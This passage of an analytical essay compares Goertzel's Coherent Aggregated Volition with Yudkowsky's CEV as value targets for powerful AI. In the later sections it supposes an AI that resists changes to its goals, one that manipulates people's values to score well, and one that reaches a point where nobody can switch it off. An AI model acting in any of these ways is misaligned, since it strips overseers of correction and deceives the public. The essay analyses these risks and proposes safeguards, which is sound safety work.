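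Still, CAV is not the better choice for wild animals, because a summary of today's values would almost certainly preserve nature as it is, while extrapolation offers at least some chance of change. Tomasik's first answer was to keep values he opposed out of the process. Another commenter objected that this would break the symmetry between people and make building AI a race, because whoever finished first could exclude everyone else. By 2013–2014 Tomasik had become more sympathetic to compromise among different values. He also wanted to spread concern for wild animals before anyone builds a powerful AI. Such a campaign can change the result of CAV as soon as it changes people's minds.

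### Letting the result change with people

Goertzel's main reply to the charge that CAV would preserve present errors is that it would evolve along with humanity. Archimedes' machine would have been a disaster because its moral code was fixed. If the Greeks had built an AI that kept summarizing the values of living people, it would have stopped supporting slavery once most people had.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that people could still change their minds while the AI was acting on the old values. Slavery ended partly because enslaved people escaped and rebelled, and because other people broke the law to help them. An AI that followed the majority's values could have stopped every escape, and free people might then have heard much less about what slavery was like. To leave room for moral change, CAV would need a rule that protects dissent even when most people want to suppress it.

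Goertzel's view of human nature also weakens the reply. In the comments on *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Ed Porter argued that society should become much more collectively intelligent before advanced AI arrives. Goertzel saw little hope that education or the internet would achieve that, and suspected that only technology that modifies or connects to the brain would do much. Without it, he expected people to remain a "conflicted, confusing, wonderfully good and terribly evil mess". If he is right, the summary will change over time without getting much better. He wasn't troubled by this, because he thought CAV could produce something valuable from people as they are.

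People's values can also get worse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how an AI built by Archimedes could recognize our ethics as progress rather than instability. CAV doesn't distinguish between the two, so if a population rejected slavery and then accepted it again a century later, CAV would follow both changes.

How often to repeat the calculation depends on how long shared moods last. If people waver independently, their changes mostly cancel out in a large population. An event that moves everyone in the same direction is more dangerous. Suppose support for imprisoning suspects without trial is normally 45%, jumps to 65% in the month after a terrorist attack and then falls back. An AI that went by the latest monthly reading would start locking suspects up, while one that averaged the last twelve readings would get 46.7% and leave the policy alone.

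The average delays good changes too. If support for ending an injustice rose permanently from 45% to 55%, the average would take seven months to pass 50%. The AI could use recent readings for actions it can easily undo and require years of steady support for those it can't.

### An AI that changes the values it records

If the programmers gave the AI the *contents* of this year's set as its goals, it would have a reason to prevent next year's calculation from changing them. Yudkowsky points out that a machine with constant goals won't let anyone tamper with them, because changing them would make it achieve less of what it now aims at.

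The programmers could instead tell the AI to satisfy whatever set the latest calculation produces. It would then accept updates, but it could score well by making people easier to satisfy, for example by persuading everyone to want less, without improving anyone's life. One remedy is to judge each attempt to influence people by the values they held before it, so that the AI may persuade them only in ways they would already accept.

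Experiments suggest that the influence could be large. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

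*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and changing its instructions up to 27% more. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so an AI good at changing people's values might do it by giving them false beliefs.

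Small effects could add up if the AI talked to people before every reading. Suppose opinion on some question averages 45 out of 100, each month's conversations raise it by 9 points, and a third of each rise lasts. The first reading would show 54. If the AI stopped talking to people after two months, the average would settle at 51, and the majority would have changed sides.

The chatbots in these studies had instructions to persuade. An AI that only answered people's questions might have less effect, but it would talk to many more people, and its designers might not notice any bias. The designers could compare its users with a randomly chosen group who don't talk to it about the question. This would detect the effect of conversations, but not the effect of living in a world that the AI has rebuilt, because the comparison group would live there too.

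CEV has a version of this problem because it predicts people's future values while its own actions help determine that future. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite regress. He was clearer that programmers may switch off a running CEV but may not steer it. If they don't like the result, they may try perhaps three designs in all, which gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Eventually somebody makes the last decision and nobody can switch the AI off.

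CAV can't have a last decision of this kind if it is to keep changing with humanity. Someone would have to hold the off switch for as long as the AI runs, and the 2010 post doesn't say who. Porter feared that powerful interest groups would never hand such a technology over to the will of the people and would use it to increase their own power. They could do this by influencing the public before each reading or by controlling the switch.

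Shock is also a poor reason to press the switch. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks even most abolitionists would recoil at marriages between black and white people. With a veto, they might have blocked one of the improvements. Frequent updates would make each change less shocking, but a long series of small, acceptable changes can still lead to a terrible result. Goertzel's experiments with repairing beliefs one at a time sometimes ended very far from where they began.

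Dividing the power to stop the AI among several independent bodies would be safer. Each could delay a new set of values but not edit it. During the delay, the AI should take no new action on the disputed question. If it kept following the old values, anyone who benefited from an existing injustice could prolong that injustice by objecting to every update.
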